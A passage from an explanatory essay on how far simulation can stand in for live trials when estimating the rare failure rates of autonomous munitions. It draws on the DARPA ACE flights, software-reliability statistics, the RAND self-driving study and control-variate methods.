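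Combining the parts is difficult because failures in different parts may have a common cause. Suppose the munition attacks only if its infrared seeker and an ordinary camera both identify a truck. Dust is present in one engagement in ten. Each sensor mistakes a bus for a truck half the time in dust and never in clean air, so its overall error rate is 5%. An engineer who assumed that the errors were independent would multiply the two rates and predict a joint error in 0.25% of engagements. But both sensors are wrong in a quarter of the dusty engagements, so the true rate is 2.5%, ten times higher.

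DOT&E's guidance lists this kind of false independence as another common pitfall. Gilmore wrote that he cared most about whether the parts and the environment, working together, represented the real system. Full live shots therefore remain important even after the parts are validated, because they check the connections between parts.

### Good enough for one question and not another

A simulation can be very accurate for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose a simulator models a munition's sideways miss as a bell curve with a standard deviation of three meters. The real munition behaves the same way in 99% of engagements, but in the other 1% a guidance fault widens the standard deviation to 15 meters. The average sideways miss is 2.4 meters in the simulator and 2.5 meters in reality. That is close enough for a commander deciding how many munitions to send against a column of trucks.

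Now suppose the commander wants to know how often the munition will land more than 15 meters to one side, where there may be a bus. In the simulator, this happens about once in 1.7 million engagements. The true rate is about once in 315, more than 5,000 times higher. Thirty live shots would probably not expose the error, because they would include a miss that large only about 9% of the time.

Testers therefore need to compare simulated and live values of the quantity that the commander's decision depends on. For rare errors, that means comparing the tail of the distribution, where they have the fewest live results. DOT&E's list of mistakes also includes relying only on data from the middle of the operational envelope, where weapons usually perform best.

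### Simulated images and neural networks

With a traditional physics model, engineers can often list what they left out and estimate how much it matters. This is much harder when the simulation supplies images to a neural network, because nobody knows exactly which details the network relies on. If simulated buses have slightly sharper edges than real ones, the network may use that sharpness to tell buses from trucks. No person would notice the difference, but the network would make more errors on real roads than in simulation.

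Researchers measure this synthetic-to-real gap by training a network on simulated images and testing it on real ones. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) did this in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* for ten kinds of vehicle, including tanks and trucks, seen by an airborne radar. They used the same 3D models of the vehicles in two simulators that calculate radar reflections differently. With the labels removed, the simulated images were hard to tell from real ones by eye, although the vehicles' radar signatures still differed noticeably. A network trained on images from both simulators correctly identified almost 88% of the real images. The gap does not account for all of the errors, because a network trained on real images would also make some.

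Camus and colleagues also report that other researchers had reached almost 95% accuracy on a different set of images, but that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favorable scenario. The makers of those images had used detailed information about the real vehicles to match the simulated ones to them. An army will rarely know an enemy's vehicles in such detail, so the lower figure may be the better guide to wartime conditions.

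Simple counts can reveal some causes of the gap between simulated and live results. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compared simulated copies of two road intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles, with recordings from lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. Each simulated frame contained about 220,000 points, while the real test frames had 50,000. The simulated streets also had no walking pedestrians. These were two of the four differences that determined how well detectors trained on the copies performed.

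Other differences come from choices that seem helpful. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 synthetic images to train networks to spot drones with thermal cameras. They brightened the drones against dark backgrounds to keep them visible, although weak contrast is one reason real drones are hard to spot. Networks trained only on synthetic images performed poorly on real ones. Even small amounts of real imagery improved them substantially, and the basic fine-tuning used just 100 real drone images.

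Many weapons tests run in the opposite direction from these studies. Testers may take a seeker trained on real images and run it in a simulator, where the simulated images could make it look better or worse than it is. They therefore cannot simply copy the 88% into their own uncertainty estimate. Paired runs are the best check here too. Testers can recreate recorded scenes in the simulator, run the same network on the real and simulated versions, and count how often its decisions differ. Visual similarity scores cannot replace this check because, as *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) points out, they measure how alike two images look, not whether a network responds to them the same way.

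Networks that steer a weapon can also depend on the simulator's quirks. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor aircraft whose controller learned to fly in simulation. The controller had trained on 40 to 50 data updates a second, but early flight tests supplied only 10 to 20. When flights failed, the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the target-detection system had caused the failures, so they replaced the real target with a virtual one to test the controller alone. It then intercepted the target but sometimes turned aggressively after passing through it, because every simulated engagement had stopped at interception and the controller had never learned what to do afterward.

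### From the simulator to the X-62A

The best-known public example of moving combat AI from simulation to live flight is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. Its developers trained AI agents for dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft. In August 2020, one agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, four teams loaded their agents onto the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot aboard. The agents flew against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the program manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

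In 2023 the agents then flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) called these the first such tests in the air.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that included no rules against overloading the airframe. Some of those victories may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real aircraft. Engineers added the rules before the live flights.

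Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, reports that test pilots also found in flight that the company's agent approached too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. The pilots suggested a rule linking closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the agent's training. The company had expected its agents to win more than 90% of matches they began on the attack and lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. An agent could presumably meet those targets in simulation and still approach too fast for a real gun shot.

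The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew. The flights therefore did not all test the same software, so testers could not treat them as one sample of 21 results. The number of changed lines does not measure how inaccurate the simulator was, since many of the changes may have had other causes.

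The program shows that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter safely with supervision. It provides much less evidence of how accurately the simulator predicted combat results. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that officials would not disclose how often the AI won. Without both predicted and actual results for the same engagements, outsiders cannot calculate any of the measures described above.

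A later Air Force project on the X-62A, Have Remy, tried to prepare agents for the gap between simulation and real flight. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school worked with Lockheed Martin to train agents to evade missiles. They varied the simulated conditions at random, hoping that real flight conditions would fall within the range the agents had practiced. The best agents moved up to more detailed simulations, and at least five took part in about six live flights in the fall of 2025.

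Aerospace America reported that the agents mostly flew the maneuvers the crews expected. Once, though, an agent rolled right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to the real aircraft, but they relied on expert judgment rather than a published comparison of predicted and actual flights. The missiles were still simulated, so the flights could show how the aircraft responded to the agents' commands, but not whether a real missile would have missed.

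## Why more simulated runs cannot lower the failure-rate bound below the simulator's error

A program that can afford thirty live shots can usually afford a million simulated engagements. More runs shrink the statistical uncertainty in the failure rate but not the systematic uncertainty from the simulator's own error, so they cannot fully make up for the missing shots. The arithmetic below shows how low the bound can go, assuming that testers have settled beforehand what counts as one engagement and what counts as an error.

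### What a clean record can show

Suppose the munition's real failure rate is p, and testers fire n independent shots. The chance that none of them ends in an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 20%, thirty clean shots would happen only about once in 800 such tests, so a clean record is strong evidence against a rate that high. It is weaker evidence against lower rates. By convention, testers look for the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

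(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After thirty shots without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%. For a larger number n of failure-free shots, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 100 therefore takes about 300 failure-free shots, and a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

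These figures are minimums. If one of the thirty shots ends in an error, the bound rises to 14.9%, and with one error, supporting the claim of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 shots. A munition also has to be much better than the claim to have good odds of passing. If its real error rate is one in 10,000, it will get through 30,000 shots without an error only 5% of the time. If the rate is one in 100,000, it will pass about 74% of the time.

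The 95% means that a munition with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this munition's rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before they fired.

Under the automotive safety standard ISO 21448, carmakers use the same rule to decide when a road test can stop, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The required distance without hazardous behavior is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted risk of passing a bad car. When α is 5%, the distance is again about three divided by the rate.

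### Adding the simulator's error

Let q be the failure rate inside the simulator, the figure testers would find if they could run it forever. The real rate is then

p = q + (p − q)

The part in brackets is the validation error. A million clean runs show, with 95% confidence, that q is below about 0.000003, and a billion clean runs lower that bound to 0.000000003. Neither bound gives any information about the validation error, which depends on how the simulated road differs from a real one.

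The table shows the sum of the two parts for two simulators. One might understate the real failure rate by as much as one percentage point, and the other by no more than 0.005 percentage points (one in 20,000).

| Clean simulated runs | Bound on q | Bound on p, error up to 1 point | Bound on p, error up to 0.005 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.305% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1.005% | 0.01% |
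| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1.0003% | 0.0053% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 1.0000003% | 0.0050003% |

With the worse simulator, the commander can never get the bound below 1%, and going from a million runs to a billion lowers it by only about 0.0003 percentage points. With the better simulator, 60,000 runs without a failure are enough to bound the failure rate at one in 10,000, but even a billion runs cannot push the bound below one in 20,000.

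The sums in the table are slightly too low to hold with 95% confidence. The bound on q has a 5% risk of being wrong, and the limit on the validation error has its own risk. If that risk is also 5%, testers can claim only 90% confidence in the sum. To get 95% overall, they could use 97.5% for each part, which raises 3/n to about 3.7/n.

### Why validation leads back to live testing

The bound depends on how testers establish that the validation error is small. Suppose they compare only outcomes, counting how often the munition attacks a bus on the range and in the simulator, and they see no such attacks in thirty live shots or a million simulated ones. At 95% confidence, the live rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so the validation error could be almost 9.5 percentage points. Adding that error to the simulated rate gives a bound of about 9.5% for the real munition, which the testers already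 had from the thirty live shots alone.

Showing that the validation error is below one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 clean live shots. The testers could have used half as many to show directly that the failure rate is below the commander's limit of one in 10,000.

The same thing happens when some trials do end in errors. With n live trials and m simulated ones, the estimated validation error has a variance, the usual measure of squared chance scatter, of

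p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m

A very large m removes the second term but leaves the first, which is exactly the variance testers would have had from the live trials alone. The argument is circular in this way only if validation compares pass and fail outcomes alone. Testers who also compare physical measurements or matched engagements can sometimes do better.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) similarly argued that validating a simulator is "as hard as validating the driving policy itself", the policy being the software that decides how the car moves. In their example, engineers show that a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate to within one in a billion, then switch to a new policy that, once in a hundred million times, does something odd that confuses human drivers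 and causes a crash. The simulated drivers may not react to the odd move, so the simulator could miss these crashes even though it was right about the old policy.

The example shows that a simulator's accuracy for one policy does not carry over to another. This is narrower than the claim it is meant to support, because it does not show that validating a simulator for a single policy always takes as much work as testing that policy. Mobileye also had a reason to stress the weaknesses of simulation, since it was proposing a set of formal driving rules as an alternative. The narrower point still matters for weapons. If engineers validate the simulator with one version of the seeker and then retrain the seeker, the new version may respond to details of the simulation that the old one ignored.

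### How many live trials unlimited runs are worth

Testers usually have a judgment about the validation error, such as "the simulator is probably within a point or so", rather than a hard limit. A Bayesian analysis can use such a judgment because it expresses beliefs as probabilities and updates them with data. Suppose the testers think the validation error is as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of t.

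If they run the simulator without limit, they learn q exactly. What they still don't know about p is the validation error, which has a variance of t². An estimate from n live trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal shows how many live trials the unlimited runs are worth:

n = p(1 − p)/t²

With p and t both 0.01, this is 0.0099/0.0001, or 99 live trials. If the simulated rate is also about 1%, the first hundred runs are worth about 50 live trials and the first thousand about 90. Further runs, however many, add at most nine more.

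A program with 30 live trials would benefit greatly from the equivalent of 99 more, but simulation adds much less when failures are rarer. If the real failure rate is one in 10,000 and the simulator's error, t, is still 0.01, unlimited simulated runs provide about as much information as one live trial. To match 30,000 live trials, the simulator would need a t of about 0.00006, which is smaller than the failure rate itself.

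The formula is an approximation that assumes the validation error follows a bell curve centered on zero and is unrelated to q. It also requires a rough value of p, which is what testers are trying to find. It is least reliable when failures are very rare, because a bell curve one percentage point wide around a rate near zero includes impossible negative failure rates. "About one live trial" therefore means "very few".

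The simulator's error could also reasonably be measured as a factor instead of in percentage points, but a factor that holds for the weapon's common errors may well fail for rare ones. If engineers are right to believe that their simulator is accurate to within a factor of ten, whatever the error rate, a million runs without an error would put the real rate below about three in 100,000, and the commander would have the evidence. But a factor can't correct for causes of error that the simulator omits. If dust causes errors and the simulator has no dust, those errors occur at a rate of zero in simulation, and multiplying that rate by ten still gives zero.

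Testers also need a source for t. If they calculate it by comparing outcomes in thirty live shots, t² is at least p(1 − p)/30, so the formula returns at most thirty shots. The live record already includes those thirty shots, so adding the formula's result to it would count them twice.

### Independence, representative conditions and a fixed system

All of these numbers rest on assumptions that a real test can easily violate, and independence is the easiest to lose without noticing. Suppose the munition has just one of the sensors from the earlier dust example, which errs in 5% of engagements overall but only in dust, and one day in ten is dusty. If testers fire thirty shots on thirty unrelated days, they will see no failures about 21% of the time. If they fire all thirty on one day, they will see no failures about 90% of the time, because the day is usually clear. The zero-failure bound would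 be 9.5% in both cases, even though the second test sampled only one day.

Simulated runs have the same problem. A million runs that reuse a dozen digital models of buses have sampled only a dozen buses.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes independence as a reasonable assumption when the software is called on rarely and both it and its surroundings effectively reset between uses. A trial with a fresh munition on a different day and a different road comes close to meeting these conditions. According to the same paper, ignoring even a slight correlation could, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found that the assumption sometimes makes little or no difference and recommended checking case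 by case. It also found that a record with no failures can give an assessor less confidence than a record with some, presumably because a long run of successes suggests that the outcomes are correlated.

Conditions also have to be as common in the tests as they are in war. Suppose the munition fails in 1% of engagements with a bus nearby and never otherwise. If a bus is nearby in one test in fifty, the measured failure rate will be about one in 5,000. If a bus is nearby in one wartime engagement in five, the true rate will be one in 500. Testers can correct for the mismatch if they know both proportions, but they rarely know the wartime one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* sets a similar condition for using the carmakers' stopping rule, which is that the test must sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous situations, including unknown ones. Nobody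 can verify this coverage directly, so testers have to argue for it from how they chose the routes.

Finally, the bound applies to only one version of the weapon. If the munition attacks a bus on the twelfth shot and engineers retrain the seeker, only the remaining eighteen shots count as evidence for the new version. Even if none of those eighteen fails, the bound is about 15%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that changing a single line of a car's planning code requires starting the test again. That rule is too strict for a change that plainly cannot affect targeting, such as a new battery gauge. But it is hard to dismiss because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a faulty repair can make software worse by an unlimited amount. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in a repair was to run the software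 for a long time afterward without a failure caused by the repair.

### From flight software to self-driving cars

The argument is older than autonomous weapons. Aviation authorities had long wanted failure rates of around one in a billion per hour for critical aircraft systems, and by the early 1990s software was running many of them. In 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers would wait more than a million years to see that failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

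Engineers hoped to avoid the wait by using a model. Three teams would write the same program separately, and the aircraft would act on the output that most versions agreed on. If each version failed once in a million executions, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Testers could measure how often each version failed and use that to calculate how often two would fail together.

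Butler and Finelli objected that the calculation depended on independence, which nobody could check at such low failure rates. In their example, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent. If the true figure were once in ten million, a hundred years of testing would probably still reveal no joint failure. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Butler and Finelli argued that a more general model of joint failures would not help, because confirming it would take far more testing than measuring one very reliable system directly.

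A weapons simulator is open to the same objection, since it also uses what testers can measure to estimate a rate they cannot. Butler and Finelli saw little hope of deriving their model from fundamental laws, because programming errors start in people's minds. A munition's flight, however, follows physical laws, so the objection applies mainly to its target recognition.

They also allowed an exception for software that receives inputs only rarely in use. If testers can supply those inputs much faster, they can demonstrate very low failure rates in a practical time. A software-in-the-loop simulation can feed a seeker images this quickly, but the images are synthetic, so the difficulty becomes the realism of the inputs rather than the length of the test.

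Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. They later wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion had prompted the work. They showed that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for some time without failing should give it only even odds of running that long again. For the munition, thirty shots without a failure would mean roughly even odds that the next thirty also succeed. A short test can leave the observer highly confident only if they were already highly confident before it.

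The two authors then asked whether a good track record could supply that initial confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A test agency whose simulation team had built ten accurate simulators would have only an 11 in 12 chance of building an accurate eleventh, even if the agency could somehow confirm that the first ten were accurate for rare errors. An 8% risk of a bad simulator is too high to support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

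Littlewood and Strigini attributed the problem to a shortage of evidence and did not expect better mathematics to solve it. They suggested designing systems so that nobody has to rely on extreme software reliability, and cited British nuclear guidelines under which analysts could never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

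The commander's claim is far more modest than one in a billion. If testers can observe the error on captive passes, they could in principle fly 100 a day and reach 30,000 in 300 days. That would be expensive, but it would take far less than a million years. The passes would test only the seeker, and only in the conditions the testers flew in.

The argument reached a much wider audience through self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers and the company wanted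 an 80% chance of showing it with the same confidence, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

The study listed simulation among several methods that might supplement road tests, but it did not explain how to convert simulated miles into real ones, and it warned that some uncertainty would remain whatever the method. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion. The real miles were about 7% of RAND's minimum, and the simulated miles could make up the rest only if someone knew the simulator's error.

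### Replies to the RAND study

Zhao and colleagues objected that the RAND calculation ignores everything engineers know before a road test begins. They developed a cautious Bayesian method in which the assessor states only a few beliefs and then assumes the worst case consistent with them. If the assessor is 90% confident before the test that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

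Their formula gives similar proportions for the munition. An assessor who is 90% confident that engineers have achieved a failure rate of one in a million would need about 7,500 live shots without a failure to support the claim of one in 10,000. With 10% confidence, the number is about 52,000. Prior knowledge can therefore save many shots, but 7,500 is still far more than thirty, and the assessor needs evidence for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues mention that failure-free simulated operation could strengthen that confidence. If most of it comes from the simulator, the calculation again depends on the simulator's possible error.

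The same work examines how far evidence from one setting supports a claim about another, such as a second city or a new software version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in city A. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing there. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, the car needs about 19 million clean miles in B, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million.

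The mathematics does not require the settings to be cities, so A could be the simulator and B the battlefield. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the simulated failure rate is no higher than one in a million, and 80% confident that the real munition is no worse than the simulated one. To support the claim of one in 10,000, the formula requires about 18,000 clean live shots after 100,000 clean simulated runs, and about 27,000 after a million. The requirement rises because, in the worst case, such a good simulated record is mostly evidence that the simulator is unrealistically easy, and the 20% doubt about the real munition remains. If the assessor had more detailed beliefs, the requirement would probably level off instead of rising, but it would not fall to zero.

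Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs that record each failure without its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Such a log might record that a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it braked for nothing or failed to brake for a real danger. A weapons log that recorded only "error", without separating attacks on buses from failures to attack trucks, would carry the same risk.

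Another reply is to allow first use without full proof. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its cars in stages, limiting the risk early on and expanding as the clean record grows. This suits robotaxis, which drive every day, much better than munitions, since armed forces fire few munitions in peacetime and may need thousands in the first week of a war.

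None of these replies gives a general way to derive a limit on a simulator's error from its realism. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, concluded that rigorous methods for measuring simulation fidelity and translating it into measurable risk were still lacking. They proposed a measure of how closely risk estimates from synthetic tests match those from real ones, and called it a first step.

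## When simulated trials can count as extra live trials

Testers can learn more from thirty live shots if they use more than each shot's pass-or-fail result. They can rerun each shot in the simulator and use the differences between the live and simulated results to correct the estimate from a much larger simulated sample. They can also test the weapon's parts separately and combine the failure rates, or measure how close each shot came to failing and extrapolate to estimate the failure rate. With any of these methods, a live shot can count as more than one pass-or-fail trial, but each method relies on an assumption that is much easier to check for common errors than for rare ones.

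### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Say the munition disables the truck in 24 of 30 live shots, or 80%. Testers make a paired run of each shot in the simulator, and 27 succeed, made up of the 24 that succeeded live and three that failed live. On these shots, the simulator overestimates the success rate by ten percentage points. The testers then simulate 10,000 more engagements from the same range of conditions, and 88% succeed. Subtracting the ten points gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

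In general, let Y be a live result, F the simulated result for the same engagement, n the number of pairs and N the number of extra simulated runs:

estimate = average of F over the N extra runs + average of (Y − F) over the n pairs

variance = Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

Extra simulator runs shrink only the first term. The second depends on how much the simulator's error varies from shot to shot. In the example, Y has a variance of 0.16 and the simulator's error, Y − F, has a variance of 0.09, so the standard error falls from 7.3 points with the live shots alone to 5.5 points with the simulator added. Without the simulator, the testers would have needed about 53 live shots to get the same standard error.

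The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the pairs measure its average error. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that the ideal simulator for this method differs from reality by a constant amount, even if that amount is large. An erratic simulator makes the estimate worse because it adds noise to the correction. If live and simulated results vary equally, the correction helps only when the correlation between them, r, is above 0.5.

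Testers can limit this harm by giving the simulator a weight, b:

estimate = average of Y + b × (average of F over the extra runs − average of F over the pairs)

A weight of zero ignores the simulator, and a weight of one gives the first formula. Statisticians call F a *control variate*, a cheap quantity that moves with the expensive one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best weight the variance is

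Var(Y)/n × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

With unlimited simulated runs, this falls to (1 − r²) × Var(Y)/n, so a live trial can be worth at most 1/(1 − r²) trials:

| Correlation r | Most that one live trial can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

With thirty live shots and r = 0.9, 300 extra runs make each live shot count as 3.8 live shots, and no number of further runs can raise that above 5.3.

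*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a closely related method of the same name. It uses a machine-learning system's predictions where weapons testers would use simulated results, and its confidence intervals need no assumptions about how that system works.

The case for counting simulated trials as extra live trials is therefore strong for averages, provided that the testing meets four requirements. The live shots must be a random sample of the conditions the commander cares about, and the extra simulated runs must come from the same mix. The weapon's software must stay the same throughout. As with other validation data, engineers must not tune the simulator on the thirty pairs.

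Thirty pairs are also a small sample for choosing the weight. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated that for bell-curve data the correlation r must exceed 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.19 for thirty shots, before the weighted method beats live data alone. They also found that if analysts use the same trials to choose the weight and to calculate the confidence interval in the usual way, the interval is always narrower than the live-only one, even when the true error is larger. In a test on protein data with 20 labeled examples and a correlation of 0.81, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Using separate trials for each step avoids this problem but raises the required correlation for thirty shots to about 0.28.

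### What robotics experiments have saved

Robotics researchers have a similar shortage of trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that most studies report success rates from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40. The researchers tested how well a robot arm whose software had learned only to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They gave partial credit for partial successes, averaged each object's scores from five starting positions, and paired 60 objects with their simulated copies.

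In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm grasp a block shaped like the letter E. They ran three separate sets of 20 paired trials and checked the results against 300 further live trials.

| Experiment | Live trials | Extra simulated trials | r | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues: tomato-trained software | 60 paired objects | Up to 700 | 0.72 | Saved over 25% of hardware trials |
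| Badithela and colleagues: general-purpose software | 60 pairs | Over 2,100 | 0.59 | Saved over 20% of hardware trials |
| Xu and colleagues: grasping a letter | 20 pairs per set | 1,000 | Not stated | Estimates of 66–71% instead of 55–75%; the 300 trials gave 65% |
| Luo and colleagues: a car's distance from other vehicles at intersections | 138 pairs | 781 | 0.995 | Matched 807 live drives |
| Luo and colleagues: a four-legged robot's speed error | 200 pairs | 400 | 0.07 | Almost none |

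The savings in the first row are about half of what the formula allows for r = 0.72, probably because the researchers used the simulator at full weight and chose intervals that remain valid in small samples, which are wider. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, but if the remaining ones were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high and comparing the pairs would not expose the error.

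In a further test by the same group, the general-purpose software had a correlation of r = 0.59 when trials began from four starting positions, one of which was hard both in reality and in simulation. When the researchers dropped the hard position, r fell to about −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator had evidently predicted little except that one position was hard. A seeker simulator might likewise achieve a good correlation just by predicting more errors at night than by day. Testers could get much of that benefit without a simulator by fixing the proportion of night shots in advance.

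The driving result is the most impressive, but the simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the actual drive, and no such recording exists for an engagement that has not happened. In the letter experiment, all three corrected estimates were at least as close to 65% as the live-only ones, but three sets are too few to estimate the usual gain.

Matching each live trial exactly in simulation may be impossible. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) dropped that requirement for a robot that stacks blocks. The researchers trained a network on 5,000 simulated trials and 100 live ones to predict success from a photograph of the starting position. They then photographed 200 more real starting positions without running the robot, and used the predictions to reduce the variance of the success rate estimated from the live trials. Weapons testers could similarly use cheap images of real roads,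 but the roads would have to be like those in the war zone, because the method's guarantee covers only the conditions that the real samples represent. Its best result, a 38% cut in variance, came from a driving test in which one kind of simulation stood in for reality.

Published correlations often cannot go into the formula, which needs the correlation across individual trials. *DreamFAR* (2026), which describes a simulator learned from video, gives r = 0.71, but this is across six averages of 32 trials each. Success totals are not enough to calculate r either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes robot programs that succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. If testers paired those trials, r could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.62, depending on which trials failed. Even at 0.62, each live trial would count as only 1.6 live trials.

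### Why unseen failures earn no extra credit

If all thirty live shots avoid the bus, the live results do not vary, and the formula for r gives zero divided by zero. If the simulator shows no attacks on buses either, all thirty differences between live and simulated results are zero. The standard error calculated from them is also zero, which understates the uncertainty. The valid upper bound on the probability of an attack is still the 9.5% from the live shots alone.

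Testers cannot estimate the correlation r for a rare error from a common result, such as whether the munition hits its target truck. A simulator may predict hits well because it models wind correctly, which has nothing to do with recognizing buses. For an error that happens once in 10,000 engagements both live and in simulation, r is almost exactly the share of real errors that the simulator reproduces in the matched engagement, so an r of 0.9 would mean it reproduces nine in ten. Testers would need about 100,000 live trials to see even ten real errors and check how many the simulator reproduces.

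Even if r were guaranteed to be 0.9, supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would still take about 5,700 clean live trials, down from 30,000. Reducing the number to 30 would require an r of about 0.9995. Luo and colleagues state that their method estimates averages, and that measuring rare extremes is a separate and critical part of validation.

Chen and Weng's own method also shows why a clever use of simulation cannot get around the problem. They treat each claimed failure rate as a set of betting odds. Before every live trial, testers use a collection of simulators to choose a bet against the claim, and they reject the claim once their winnings have multiplied the original stake by twenty. The resulting 95% intervals are valid even if the simulators are terrible, because only live results settle the bets. With 30 or fewer real trials, Chen and Weng got intervals about 32% narrower than those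 of comparable methods. (In several of their tests the "simulators" were invented distributions, so part of the gain probably came from better statistics and not from knowledge of the robot.)

If the claimed failure rate is p, a fair bet on a clean trial multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − p). Thirty clean trials multiply it by at least twenty only if p is at least 9.5%, the same value as the zero-failure bound. Even a bettor who knew beforehand that every trial would be clean could do no better.

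Adding trials from a biased simulator can make an estimate less accurate. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared several learned simulators with a conventional one and found that the weaker ones overstated success most where actual success was low, because they showed failed grasps as completed.

### Corrections that change with conditions

A single average correction hides differences between conditions, so the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a more detailed one in 2001. In simplified form, their model is

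live result = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x is the set of conditions, such as distance and sun angle, and θ is a setting that nobody knows exactly, such as how warm bus engines run. The term δ(x), called the *discrepancy*, is the error that remains even with the best value of θ. Analysts start with a probability distribution for θ and δ(x) and update both together as live data arrive.

If the munition lands one meter farther off than predicted at one kilometer and three meters farther off at three kilometers, the model will estimate a discrepancy of about two meters for shots from two kilometers. At six kilometers, where there are no live data, the estimate moves back toward whatever the analysts assumed at the start. Its uncertainty also grows back to its starting size, which reflects the lack of data better than applying the average correction everywhere would.

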